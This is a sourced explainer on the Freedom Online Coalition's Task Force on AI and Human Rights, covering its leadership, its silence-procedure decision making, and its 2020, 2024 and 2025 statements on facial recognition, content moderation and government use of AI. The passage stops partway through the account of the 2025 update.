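# The Freedom Online Coalition's Task Force on AI and Human Rights

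## What is the task force, and who runs it?

The Task Force on AI and Human Rights (TFAIR, or T-FAIR in its early years) is a working group of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. Canada set it up in early 2020 to help write a joint statement on artificial intelligence, which the coalition launched that November. The task force also led work on an updated statement, launched in June 2025. As of February 2026, the governments of the Netherlands and Germany ran the task force with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a non-governmental organisation that works on laws affecting civil society.

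### The coalition behind it

Governments founded the Freedom Online Coalition at the first Freedom Online Conference, in The Hague on 8 and 9 December 2011, according to its current rulebook, the *Terms of Reference*. Earlier that year, Arab Spring protesters had organised through social media, and the governments they opposed had responded with censorship and surveillance. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces the coalition's founding to these events in *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*. Members hold that the rights people have offline must also be protected online. The coalition had 32 members when the task force launched its first statement, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 Pre-Event #65 Promoting Rights-Respecting AI* (2020), and 41 in July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition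 Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The coalition is not a legal entity, and its members fund it voluntarily. Its joint statements set out shared positions and call for action, but they don't bind even the governments that agreed to them, and the rules contain no penalty for ignoring them. A member that falls short of its commitments can in principle be removed, but normally only after a review and only if no other member objects. DFRLab reported that, as of late 2022, the coalition had never used this procedure.

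One government chairs the coalition for a year and may serve a second. The chair draws up an annual Program of Action and leads the work on it. A smaller group of member governments, the Friends of the Chair, supports the chair and stands in when there is none, as happened in 2020. In 2023 this group became the Steering Committee (*End of Year Report 2023*). It meets roughly once a month, and the coalition publishes the minutes, which are the source for most of the task force's history below.

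The Support Unit, the coalition's secretariat, takes notes, organises calls and keeps the contact lists. It is based within Global Partners Digital, a London organisation, and in 2022 it had three dedicated staff and a budget of just over $625,000. The Advisory Network, which began work in 2018, brings in people from civil society, universities, business and technical organisations, who serve either in a personal capacity or on behalf of an organisation. They may propose topics for statements and comment on drafts, but only a member government can block a text.

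### Adopting a text by silence

The coalition tries to decide by consensus, usually by sending a finished text to every member government with a deadline. If no government objects in writing by then, the text counts as agreed. A single government can end the procedure by sending its reasons to the chair or the Support Unit. Because governments that have no view or haven't read the text also count as agreeing, adoption is weaker evidence of support than a signature would be.

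The periods were long in 2020, and by August members were asking for shorter ones. The coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #5* (2020) record the figures they suggested, which match the present rules.

| Stage | Rules in 2020 | Present rules |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a draft by the Friends of the Chair (now the Steering Committee) | 15 days | 7 days |
| Silence procedure, as a rule | 30 calendar days | 15 calendar days |
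| Silence procedure, expedited | 10 working days | 5 working days |

Members did not always plan around the official silence periods. The coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #2* (2020) shows that in April 2020 the United States was preparing a statement on COVID-19 and intended to allow five days of silence, when the rules then set ten working days for urgent cases. The minutes give no reason for the difference.

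A text can still go ahead if a government breaks the silence. Under the present rules, the Steering Committee may put the matter to a secret vote, in which at least half the members must take part and two-thirds of those voting must approve. A statement can also be issued through an opt-in process, in which the lead drafter invites governments to sign individually and the text goes out only in the signatories' names. Finland proposed this process in October 2021, according to the coalition's *Friends of the Chair Call #8 (October)* (2021). The following year Canada, then chair, led an effort to add an opt-in process for statements about particular countries to the rules. In its *Program of Action 2026* (2025), the coalition warns in a footnote to its list of past work that some outputs did not pass by consensus and may not reflect every member's position.

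### How Canada set up the group

According to the coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #13* (2020), Canada announced the task force on that monthly call, held on 26 February 2020. While updating the other governments on a planned joint statement about AI, Canada said it would create a group to support the drafting. The minutes also record that Ghana's term as chair was about to end and the coalition had found no successor, so the Friends of the Chair would act as chair from 1 March to 31 December. The task force was set up, and its first statement was written and launched, in a year when no single government was responsible for the coalition's agenda. Finland took over as chair in January 2021.

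By the next call, on 25 March, governments had volunteered to join. Canada had sent them a questionnaire asking for comments on a briefing note and the group's terms of reference, according to the coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #1* (2020). The pandemic had forced the cancellation of the coalition's in-person meetings, including one planned for June in Costa Rica. Members thought the task force could continue as planned, since drafting and discussion could happen online. Canada and the Support Unit aimed to hold the task force's first call in the first week of April, but it took place on 23 April.

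### Who has led it

Canada led the task force alone in 2020 and 2021, and Germany took over in early 2022. ICNL joined Germany in the first half of 2023, and the Netherlands joined them around the start of 2025. Some of these dates are approximate because they are inferred from who reported for the group at successive meetings.

Canada's departure is the hardest to date. Canada was still reporting for the task force in March 2021 (*Minutes of the March FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting*, 2021) and again on 24 November 2021. *Friends of the Chair Call #9 (November)* (2022) records that the group was then seeking another year's mandate and that Germany had offered to chair it in 2022. On 23 February 2022 Germany was absent and the Support Unit gave the update (*Friends of the Chair monthly call #2*, 2022). Germany gave it on 30 March (*Friends of the Chair monthly call #3*, 2022), and by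 June the coalition was describing Germany as the group's chair (*Friends of the Chair Monthly Call Minutes June*, 2022).

So Canada handed over the task force between late November 2021 and the end of March 2022, most likely at the turn of the year, when the old mandate ran out. It may have done so because it became chair of the whole coalition in 2022, but these minutes don't include a reason.

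At a coalition meeting in San José, Costa Rica, on 5 June 2023, Germany told members that ICNL had recently become co-chair of the task force (*FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting Report*, 2023). Until then, only governments had led it.

The Netherlands chaired the coalition in 2024 but did not yet co-chair the task force. The coalition's *End of Year Report 2024* (2025) lists Germany and ICNL as the only co-chairs that year. The Dutch government first appears as a co-chair with them in January 2025, in the coalition's *Minutes FOC Steering Committee Monthly meeting 1 Jan 2025* (2025). On this record, the Netherlands became a co-chair about three years after Canada left, so the two never led the task force together.

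### Who takes part, and how the group works

The Freedom Online Coalition's member governments and members of its Advisory Network may join the task force. The group's web page, *Task Force on AI and Human Rights*, describes a mix of states, academics, civil society and industry, and a special effort to include people from the Global South. Others have taken part by invitation. In August 2020 Canada invited "external consultees" (people and organisations outside the coalition and the Advisory Network) to a briefing planned for September.

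The participants are much harder to identify. The web page names only the three leaders, and when Canada thanked governments for their interest in March 2020, the minutes did not list them. Switzerland is a member in 2026 because it chairs the coalition, and the current rules make the chair a member of every task force.

Zach Lampell, a senior legal adviser at ICNL, introduced himself as co-chair at an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, according to the forum's captions, *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). Digital Watch's account of the same session, *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025), also lists Maria Adebahr, Germany's cyber ambassador, as co-chair. Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, also spoke, but Digital Watch does not call him a co-chair.

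Finland was planning a call on AI education with Canada in August 2020, and speakers from Google addressed the task force in March 2022, but this doesn't establish that either Finland or Google was a member. An outsider cannot tell from this which companies, or even which governments beyond the leaders, regularly attend meetings.

The task force holds monthly meetings, where participants share news about negotiations elsewhere and plan drafts and events. It also holds learning calls, which are online briefings where experts or governments explain an issue. One on 13 August 2020 covered Estonia's perspective on human rights and AI policy. The group is meant to meet monthly but has not always done so, at least at the start of the year. The first call of 2022 was in February. In 2024 the group did not meet until 26 March, according to the coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting 3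 Minutes March 2024* (2024).

### The mandate for 2026

Under the present rules, the Steering Committee approves a task force's mandate for one calendar year, by silence procedure. The mandate must include at least one concrete diplomatic goal. Leaders who want another year have to make a convincing case for it.

On 30 October 2025, the steering committee again discussed whether to keep the task force. Switzerland, the incoming chair, was open to keeping it and wanted concrete outcomes from it. Luxembourg argued against dropping it because AI was getting so much attention. The coalition's *Minutes FOC Steering Committee 10 30 October 2025* (2026) record these exchanges and give TFAIR's full name as the "Task Force on AI and Responsible Innovation". This looks like a slip, since the December minutes use the usual name again.

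Germany and the Netherlands presented a draft mandate on 4 December. It had three goals, set out in the coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #11 2025* (2026):

- promoting the coalition's ideas on rights-based AI at international meetings in 2026;
- coordinating among diplomats so that non-governmental groups could take part in the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and other forums;
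- building members' knowledge of how AI use affects human rights.

Only the goal about access to the Global Dialogue comes close to something an outsider could later check. Luxembourg wanted to include neglected problems such as AI's social and economic effects. Members also discussed an "AI tracker" and postponed the idea to the task force's own call on 12 December.

The Steering Committee presumably approved the renewal, because the group was active early in 2026. On 25 February the Netherlands reported on the task force's session about AI in digital public infrastructure at the AI Impact Summit in India. It also reported on a learning call about technical standards, where the main difficulty was that engineers and human rights specialists tend to misunderstand each other. Germany invited members to suggest further topics. The coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026*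 (2026) records these reports and shows no sign of a change of leadership.

ICNL's place was less secure than those of the two governments because it leads the task force as a member of the Advisory Network. The mandate of the network's current members was due to expire in June 2026, and a committee was still reviewing the network's terms of reference and the process for choosing the next cohort.

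## How was the 2020 statement written, and what does it say?

Work on the AI statement was running late before the task force existed. In March 2019 Canada said it was interested in leading a text on "Artificial Intelligence and Internet Freedom", according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Call Minutes* (2021). By October Canada expected drafting to begin shortly, and the Advisory Network was preparing advice on the text's focus, according to the coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #10* (2019). But the coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #11* (2020) record that in January 2020 Canada was still asking governments what the statement should cover.

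Part of the trouble was how the coalition wrote statements in general. At a meeting in Accra, Ghana, on 5 February 2020, Canada reported that an earlier statement on civic space had taken more than a year to finish, and that the AI work faced the same complexities as the other texts. Governments worried that statements were too broad and took so long that they lost momentum. According to the meeting's minutes, Canada wanted to try a task force, which Estonia and the Netherlands had just used to write a statement on cybersecurity laws (Freedom Online Coalition, 2020).

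### Choosing two technologies

By 29 April, six days after its first call, the new task force planned to concentrate on facial recognition and content moderation. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes for that day, it chose these topics because of the Advisory Network's recommendations.

The Advisory Network's advice probably settled a choice Canada was already leaning towards, at least on content moderation. Canada had proposed content moderation in January as a topic for the coalition's 2020 programme, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #12* (2020). In a public notice that summer, the Freedom Online Coalition (2020) said the task force's members had picked the two technologies because of their "disproportionate risk to human rights". This is compatible with the network's role, since Advisory Network members could join the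 task force.

### Briefings, consultation and drafts

The task force scheduled a learning call on facial recognition and AI algorithms for 11 June. The three presenters were all from the Advisory Network: its co-chairs, Bernard Shen and Mallory Knodel, and Elonnai Hickok. Anyone could attend, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #3* (2020). Later that month Canada confirmed that the call had taken place and said another, on content moderation, would follow in July. Austria led a second project for the group, a map of the organisations involved in governing AI (Freedom Online Coalition, 2020).

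People outside the coalition had their first organised chance to comment on 29 July, at an hour-long online workshop during RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology. Hickok was to present content moderation and Shen facial recognition, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #4* (2020). Online comments were open until 14 August. Canada had not yet started writing, so comments could still shape the draft. But the public notice invited civil society groups to refine the human rights implications of two technologies that the task force had already chosen, so a group more worried about something else, such as automated welfare decisions, was too late to influence that choice.

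In May, Canada expected to start drafting the statement within a month. By late July, it planned to start in mid-August and send a first draft to the wider coalition in mid-September. On 26 August, Canada moved the first draft forward to 2 September, less than three weeks after the online consultation closed, and planned to use the faster silence procedure for the final text, according to the Freedom Online Coalition.

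By 30 September Canada was merging comments from member governments, task force participants, the Advisory Network and external consultees. It hoped to circulate a second draft by the end of that week, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #6* (2020).

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #7* (2020) show that the silence procedure opened on Monday 26 October and closed on Thursday 5 November. That is nine working days at most, when the rules then set ten for an urgent text. The launch was at 12:40 UTC on the day the procedure closed, so an objection that day would have left Canada hosting the event without a statement to launch. Apparently no government objected, because the coalition launched the statement on schedule.

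### How much did the Advisory Network shape?

The evidence that the Advisory Network had influence is good for the choice of topic, fairly good for the briefings, and much weaker for the wording. The September minutes show that network members commented on the coalition's two latest draft statements, on AI and on disinformation, but don't include the comments or indicate which ones Canada accepted. The coalition's minutes also don't identify any government that objected to a particular passage of the AI text.

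Even without the drafts, it is clear that the statement's scope widened between July and late October. In July the task force was consulting on "facial recognition technology", but the final statement covers remote biometric identification, which also includes recognising people by their irises or the way they walk. The change could have come from an Advisory Network member, a consultee or a government.

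Members had discussed how to track edits better. In June Ireland suggested that the Support Unit circulate all comments on drafts to members, for transparency. The United Kingdom proposed a traffic light system, with red for unacceptable wording, orange for preferences and green for new ideas. Either proposal would have made the bargaining easier to follow inside the coalition, though not necessarily for the public. In July Canada added that whoever led a statement should plan how to involve the Advisory Network and set expectations from the start.

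### The dispute over privacy wording

Governments disagreed about privacy in 2020, but it isn't clear that they disagreed about it in this statement. On 28 October, two days into the silence period, Canada told the Friends of the Chair that there had been disagreements "during the drafting of multiple statements" over how members recognise privacy in law, and that positions on the issue had evolved. At the next full meeting, on 23 November, Canada described privacy language as wording that some members could not accept in recent negotiations. The Freedom Online Coalition (2020) did not name the members or the statements in its minutes of that meeting, and it issued five statements that year.

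The AI statement uses the phrase "privacy rights" twice and never "the right to privacy", although it refers to "the right to freedom of expression" and "the right to equal protection of the law". Diplomats at the United Nations were using the standard phrase at the time. In August, Germany and Brazil were updating a UN resolution on "the Right to Privacy in the Digital Age". The looser plural might have suited governments that protect various privacy interests in law but resist recognising a single general right. This is an inference from the wording, and no minutes confirm it.

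Canada may also simply have reused earlier wording. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on COVID-19 and Internet Freedom*, which Canada helped to lead in May 2020, already had "privacy rights online" in a very similar opening paragraph. But that statement could itself have been one of the disputed texts, in which case Canada would have been reusing a compromise.

At the November meeting, the United Kingdom said that footnotes had helped in drafting and that terms could be anchored in international law. It may have been referring to the *FOC Joint Statement on Spread of Disinformation Online*, which it led with Finland and which has a footnote on the words "human rights". The AI statement has six footnotes, none about privacy. Canada agreed to write standard privacy language for future negotiations.

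### What the governments agreed to

The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020) describes the problem and then makes ten calls to action. The coalition addressed the calls to states in general, not just its members, and asked them to "work towards" the actions with companies, civil society and academics.

After a paragraph on what AI can do for medicine and environmental science, the governments set out two main concerns. One is remote biometric identification. They took their description from Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, who in 2012 identified five features of the power it can give governments. They can identify:

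- many people at once;
- from a distance;
- in public space;
- without notice or consent;
- continuously.

The other concern is automated content moderation, which governments can use for censorship. The coalition warned that this may discourage people from speaking or assembling online and may undermine elections. It wrote that some states, which it did not name, use both technologies for unlawful surveillance and censorship, often with tools from private companies.

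The statement mainly calls on states to oppose the use of AI "for repressive and authoritarian purposes" and to refrain from it themselves. Such uses include targeting human rights defenders or discriminating against marginalised communities. The statement also calls on states not to interfere arbitrarily or unlawfully with online platforms, and to ensure that their counter-terrorism and security laws comply with human rights law.

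The more practical provisions concern governments' own use of AI. Public bodies, and the companies or civil society groups working for them, should protect human rights through steps such as due diligence and impact assessments. Assessments should cover at least human rights risks, start before a system goes into use, and continue for as long as it runs. The people likely to be harmed most should have a chance to contribute to the assessments.

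In Accra, members had identified the choice between "should" and "must" as a recurring problem in their statements. In the ten calls to action, the governments never used "must". They mostly used "should", but wrote that states "need to" make sure that public-sector AI complies with their human rights obligations and provide an effective remedy for alleged violations. These two commitments are the firmest in the list, and both largely restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties.

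The provisions on companies are gentler. States should encourage companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which already existed and are voluntary for companies. On transparency, states should promote efforts to share information about:

- how companies use people's data to refine AI systems, and whether people can opt out;
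- how software removes, flags, downranks or demonetises posts;
- how users can appeal when software removes their content;
- what oversight exists, such as human monitoring for effects on human rights.

The statement also calls on states and companies to work towards greater openness with independent researchers, for example by giving them access to appropriate data. It calls for public education about AI, including for people who build it or make policy on it.

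### An example: cameras in railway stations

Suppose an interior ministry wants to buy cameras that scan the faces of everyone in the country's main railway stations and compare them with a list of wanted people. If the ministry doesn't tell travellers, the system has all five features of remote biometric identification. To follow the statement, the ministry would do roughly this:

1. **Decide whether to use it.** The ministry would involve civil society, academics and the groups most at risk in deciding "if and how" to use the cameras, and would weigh the benefits against the effects on human rights.
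2. **Assess the risks before deployment.** The ministry and its supplier would carry out due diligence and an impact assessment, and make the process transparent where possible. If the software misidentified members of an ethnic minority more often than other people, this is where the problem should come to light.
3. **Keep checking.** The ministry would re-evaluate the system throughout its life and look for effects that nobody intended or foresaw.
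4. **Put things right.** A traveller whom the police wrongly stopped because of a false match would need access to an effective remedy. The statement doesn't specify whether that means a court, a regulator or compensation.

The first step is more demanding than it looks, because "if" allows the ministry to decide against buying the cameras. But the statement gives nobody outside the ministry the power to make that decision. It doesn't require a court order, set a minimum accuracy or limit how long police may keep the images. The ministry could follow the recommended process, find serious risks, publish its findings and buy the cameras anyway. The only obstacle would be its general duty to respect human rights law.

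### Where the text leaves room

The effect of that general duty depends largely on how governments read it. The coalition condemned surveillance that is "arbitrary or unlawful". A ministry with a statute authorising its cameras would say that they are lawful, and that they aren't arbitrary because it uses them only to find wanted people. The qualifier comes from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Human rights lawyers usually read "arbitrary" to cover some intrusions that national law allows, so a statute alone shouldn't be enough to justify the cameras. The coalition did not explain in the statement how to tell which intrusions are arbitrary.

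The central call has a similar gap, because the governments did not define "repressive and authoritarian purposes", and few governments would describe their own purposes that way. It is also unclear whether the sentence's closing words, "in violation of international human rights law", apply to the whole call or only to the examples of targeting and discrimination just before them. If they apply to the whole call, states are agreeing to avoid only what the law already forbids.

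Smaller qualifiers could limit what people can find out about how a system works. The statement says states should make assessments transparent "wherever possible" and explain how users can opt out of data collection "if reasonable". It also calls for transparency to protect intellectual property, so the camera supplier could try to withhold its error rates as a trade secret.

The statement does not ban facial recognition or any other technology. ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces* reports that in 2021 the heads of the European Union's two data protection bodies called for a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible places, which they considered the "necessary starting point" for preserving freedoms. They were giving advice, whereas Canada needed a text to which none of 32 governments would object.

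### The launch

Canada launched the statement in an online session of the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. Canadian and Finnish officials spoke alongside Shen, who co-chaired the Advisory Network and was an assistant general counsel at Microsoft. The other panellists were Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Juliana Sakai of Transparência Brasil.

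According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Promoting Rights-Respecting AI* (2020), examples from Brazil raised in the discussion indicated that many policymakers who use AI lack training and cannot test it for bias or check how well it works. In a case like the railway station example, an impact assessment by such officials might be of little use, even if they followed the statement's process faithfully.

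The panel broadly agreed that nobody should use AI for authoritarian or repressive ends. But the session summary lists three subjects for further discussion: AI's long-term effects on democracy, civic life and the rule of law; harm that results from legitimate aims; and the use of surveillance technology in established democracies. The ministry's cameras could raise all three. An elected government might buy them to catch violent criminals, but they would also record where everyone else went.

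## What did the task force do between 2021 and 2024?

After the November launch, Canada held one-to-one calls with governments and outside experts about what the task force should do in 2021. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #8* (2020), Canada wanted individual governments to take the lead on the statement's calls to action, with workshops to help carry them out. It also hoped to use the statement's wording at the United Nations and to work with the Vatican on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from earlier in 2020.

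The task force kept up its meetings and briefings, but there is little sign of the more ambitious work.

| Plan in December 2020 | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|
| Monthly meetings and learning calls | These continued, with some gaps |
| Governments leading on individual calls to action | No government is on record as leading one |
| Workshops on carrying out the statement | No sign of any in 2021; the workshops of 2023 were about generative AI and AI governance |
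| Using the wording at the UN | An event planned for July 2021, outcome unclear |
| Work with the Vatican on the Rome Call | No further mention |
| Contributing to the coalition's 2021 conference | Similar wording in the conference year's declaration |

The coalition's own plan for the year was more modest than Canada's. In its *Program of Action 2021*, members undertook to "promote" the AI statement and coordinate a strategy for using it, whereas they undertook to support the implementation of the recommendations in their digital inclusion statement.

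The last row of the table is the most encouraging. In the Helsinki Declaration of December 2021, members condemned the use of digital technologies "for repressive and authoritarian purposes", the central phrase of the AI statement. They also criticised the use of facial recognition for political repression. But governments often reuse wording they have already agreed, so the shared wording doesn't establish that the task force contributed to the declaration.

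### Briefings and outside negotiations

In March 2021 the task force held learning calls on gender and AI and on AI ethics, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting* (2021). Three more calls followed in April, covering AI and privacy, UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of AI, and a consultation by the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The Netherlands told other governments that the UNESCO and Council of Europe calls had been very useful, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #3 (April)* (2021).

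Canada planned to attend UNESCO's meetings in late April and was looking for ways to use the statement's wording in the Council of Europe consultation. The minutes from that spring don't mention a task force submission to either body. Both bodies later produced texts on AI and human rights, but many governments and organisations were pressing for similar things, and the minutes don't link any particular passage to the coalition.

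The UN Human Rights Council was due to consider a resolution on new and emerging technologies, and Canada was working with Finland on a task force event alongside it in July. The event was Canada's best chance to present the statement to governments outside the coalition, but it is unclear whether it took place. Canada and the United Kingdom also planned a session on AI and surveillance at RightsCon in June, but the only RightsCon session on the coalition's April list of coming events was about digital equality.

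Germany continued the briefings after it took over in 2022. Experts from companies, universities and civil society spoke to the group about how to design, monitor, adjust and regulate algorithms, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting & Expo* (2022).

Some of the follow-up on surveillance happened separately from the task force. In April 2022 the United States told members that it was drafting principles on how governments should use surveillance technology, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting* (2022). The coalition published the voluntary principles in March 2023, and 11 governments outside it endorsed them. The coalition's review of 2023 credits the United States with leading the work and doesn't list it among the task force's activities.

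### Two documents that may never have been finished

Austria's map of AI governance bodies does not appear in Canada's plans for 2021 or in the coalition's later accounts of the task force's work. Austria may have finished the map for internal use, but there is no evidence that it did. In 2023 the task force invited outsiders to present a similar tool, the Global Digital Policy Tracker, which follows new rules on AI and online platforms.

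Canada's promised standard wording on privacy got further. Canada was due to share a document in January 2021, and by the end of March it had received comments and was finalising the text. On 28 April it still had not circulated the revised version, and the available record ends there. Canada meant the document for internal use, so the lack of a published version is weak evidence that it failed.

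The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights 2025* (2025) still uses "privacy rights", the looser phrase from 2020. If Canada had hoped to move all members to "the right to privacy", it apparently did not succeed.

### Who used the 2020 statement?

The most specific example came on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after the launch. Canada told members that the Nigeria Network of NGOs, one of the outside groups the task force had consulted, had cited the statement in a parliamentary brief on AI. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes, the network also hoped to promote the statement at a national conference in December. Canada was describing another group's document, and it did not report what the parliamentarians did with the brief.

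At the same meeting Sweden said, without giving examples, that it had used language from all of the coalition's joint statements. In March 2021 Canada added that translators were working on versions of the AI statement in four languages.

The record for another of that year's statements, on cybersecurity laws, is much better. In February 2020 at least ten governments, including Estonia, Ghana and the United Kingdom, referred to it in a UN working group, and several cited it again in written comments on the group's draft report. The UN talks were already under way when the coalition launched that statement, so there was an obvious place to use it. The AI statement had no such venue, and in March 2021 Canada was still looking for one.

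Some uses of the joint statements would leave no public record, such as a diplomat copying a sentence into a briefing note. In a review of its first decade, the Freedom Online Coalition (2021) said joint statements helped governments frame their own positions and prepare diplomatic interventions, and in some cases improve coordination between ministries.

### The Global Digital Compact

The task force also contributed to the coalition's submission on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. As chair of the coalition in 2022, Canada asked the task force and three other working groups to prepare contributions. The coalition combined these with wording from its existing statements and sent the result to the UN in March 2023.

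Most of the chapter on AI in the Freedom Online Coalition submission repeats the 2020 statement, although the "need to" in the call about public-sector AI became "shall". The task force added three recommendations of its own:

- Companies should share more with each other and with independent experts about how search engine algorithms work, bring their criteria for moderating search results closer together, and tell users more about that moderation.
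- Companies should find ways to stop new technologies from reproducing discrimination through their data, algorithms and training.
- Civil society groups should teach the public about AI's effects on human rights, and companies and governments should give them the information they need to do so.

These are odd priorities for a group led by a government. Only the last gives governments anything to do, which is to provide information. The new recommendations don't mention surveillance or police use of AI, though the repeated passages partly cover these topics. According to a notice above them, the task force's views may not be those of all members, so these mild requests lacked the standing of a joint statement.

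The final compact similarly calls on technology companies to be more open about how they moderate and recommend content. But this was a common demand by 2024, and the compact's main steps on AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, are not among the task force's three recommendations. The Freedom Online Coalition wrote in its review of 2024 that negotiators had used its proposals on human rights and on involving non-governmental groups, and that the final text reinforced many of its principles. The coalition drew up those proposals later, through its diplomats in national capitals, Geneva and New York. Its claim is plausible, but the coalition was assessing its own work, and it didn't attribute any passage to the task force in the review.

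### Plans to respond to misuse of AI

In June 2023 Germany described two more practical projects to the other members. The task force wanted to compile "platform reporting tools on AI" and was exploring a "coordinated action tool" that governments could use against misuse of AI. The minutes don't explain either term. At a RightsCon panel three days later, Germany and its new co-chair, ICNL, gave a fuller idea of the purpose. They spoke of working with academics and civil society on platforms that would monitor misuse and so support "efficient diplomatic action".

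With such a system, if a government used facial recognition to track the organisers of a protest, a local group could have reported it, the task force could have checked the report, and several embassies could have raised the case together. In the 2020 statement, members had condemned this kind of surveillance in general, but they had no agreed way to act on a particular case.

There is no evidence that the task force built either tool. The Freedom Online Coalition mentioned neither project in its review of 2023. It listed the group's activities as the RightsCon panel, two learning calls, a workshop on generative AI in Geneva in November, and a two-day workshop in Berlin in December, where participants suggested priorities for 2024.

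One explanation is that the work overlapped with a wider effort by governments and Advisory Network members, who were already designing a "toolbox" for responding quickly to any human rights crisis online. They disagreed about methods. The United Kingdom suggested options that would escalate with the seriousness of the case, while Germany doubted that naming and shaming would change how states behave and preferred to raise problems discreetly. A public register of AI misuse would have fitted badly with Germany's preference for discretion, although Germany was helping to lead the group that proposed the tools. The idea persisted in the 2025 statement, which calls for reporting mechanisms, and members were still discussing an "AI tracker" that December.

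### The 2024 statement on governments' own use of AI

In September 2024 the coalition issued a second statement on AI, this time about how governments themselves should build, buy and use it. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced it at a coalition event during the UN General Assembly in New York. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024), members called on governments to do seven things:

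1. Comply with international law, including human rights law, at every stage of an AI system's life.
2. Assess high-risk systems before using them, and refrain from deploying any whose risks are incompatible with human rights.
3. Monitor systems in use, and stop using them "as soon as is practicable" if the risks remain unacceptable.
4. Train staff to understand a system's limits and to avoid trusting its output automatically.
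5. Disclose high-risk uses to the public, and let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions when appropriate.
6. Notify people when a system leads to a decision that harms their rights or safety, and provide human review and a remedy where appropriate.
7. Build these practices into contracts with outside suppliers.

High-risk systems are those that affect human rights or safety, for example in policing, health care or public benefits. The railway cameras from the earlier example would count. The interior ministry could have bought them under the 2020 statement despite finding serious risks. Under the 2024 text, it should not deploy them if the risks are incompatible with human rights. If such risks emerge later and it cannot reduce them enough, it should switch the cameras off. A traveller harmed by a false match should be told that an AI system was involved.

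Members suggested testing systems in realistic conditions and checking them for racial and other bias, but only as steps that an assessment "may include". They also accepted that implementation would vary between countries.

The largest gap in the pledge is national security. Members wrote that the use of AI for national security was "best addressed through separate processes" and that they did not intend the pledge to apply to it, but they did not define national security. A ministry could therefore argue that the pledge did not cover cameras it bought to find terrorists, even though the pledge would cover the same cameras if it bought them to catch pickpockets. The ministry would still have its duties under human rights law, but it could set aside the more practical commitments in the list.

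The United States drafted the statement, according to the coalition's review of the year. The coalition's launch notice, *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies*, adds that member governments, the Advisory Network and the task force were consulted during the drafting. The task force lists the statement on its web page, but this time it was only consulted. Neither account identifies anything that the task force changed.

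### Holding governments to their promises

Members knew that they were better at agreeing on texts than at acting on them. In March 2021 the coalition surveyed its member governments for its tenth anniversary, and 16 of the 32 replied. The Freedom Online Coalition (2021) then reported that it lacked a strategy for moving from writing norms to putting them into practice. The United States, Ghana, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Germany argued for that shift. Members also complained that few people knew about the coalition and that their ministries lacked the staff to take part fully. At the October 2022 meeting in Rome, participants were still discussing how to improve ministries' understanding of the coalition.

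One suggestion in the survey was to audit every member under the coalition's rules. This would have tested whether governments kept their commitments at home, rather than whether they quoted the coalition's language abroad. It would also have been awkward, because the governments would have been deciding whether to face an audit themselves.

The Advisory Network pressed the issue from outside government. Its discussion with member governments in November 2020 touched on the decline of internet freedom, though the minutes don't make clear whether they talked about members' own records. By June 2023 the network was calling for more transparency and accountability, and the United States cited those calls as one reason for revising the coalition's rules. The coalition later said the revision had strengthened members' accountability, but a single objection can still normally prevent a member's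 removal.

New Zealand raised a more basic problem at the June 2023 meeting, according to the Freedom Online Coalition. It questioned whether joint statements, which take so long to draft, were suited to urgent problems, and suggested assessing their effect. The following year the coalition contributed to a paper on joint statements commissioned by the secretariat of the Media Freedom Coalition, a similar group of governments. The paper found, among other things, that joint statements needed clearer objectives and more specific calls to action. Members discussed it in The Hague in October 2024, a month after issuing the second AI statement. The calls in that statement were more specific than those of 2020, but governments had not agreed to report to the coalition on whether they followed them.

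## What changed in the 2025 statement, and who signed it?

By 2025 the task force's statement was out of date. Governments had agreed on it two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Netherlands told other members that a more comprehensive text was needed because AI and its risks had developed rapidly since then and new geopolitical pressures had emerged, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #4 2025* (2025).

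### Seven weeks of drafting

The Netherlands, Germany and ICNL led the update. The earliest known step is an in-person meeting in February 2025, which Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, mentioned at the launch. The Internet Governance Forum's error-prone captions give the venue as "the civil rights conference", but Noorman probably meant RightsCon, which took place in Taipei that month. It isn't clear who attended or what they asked for.

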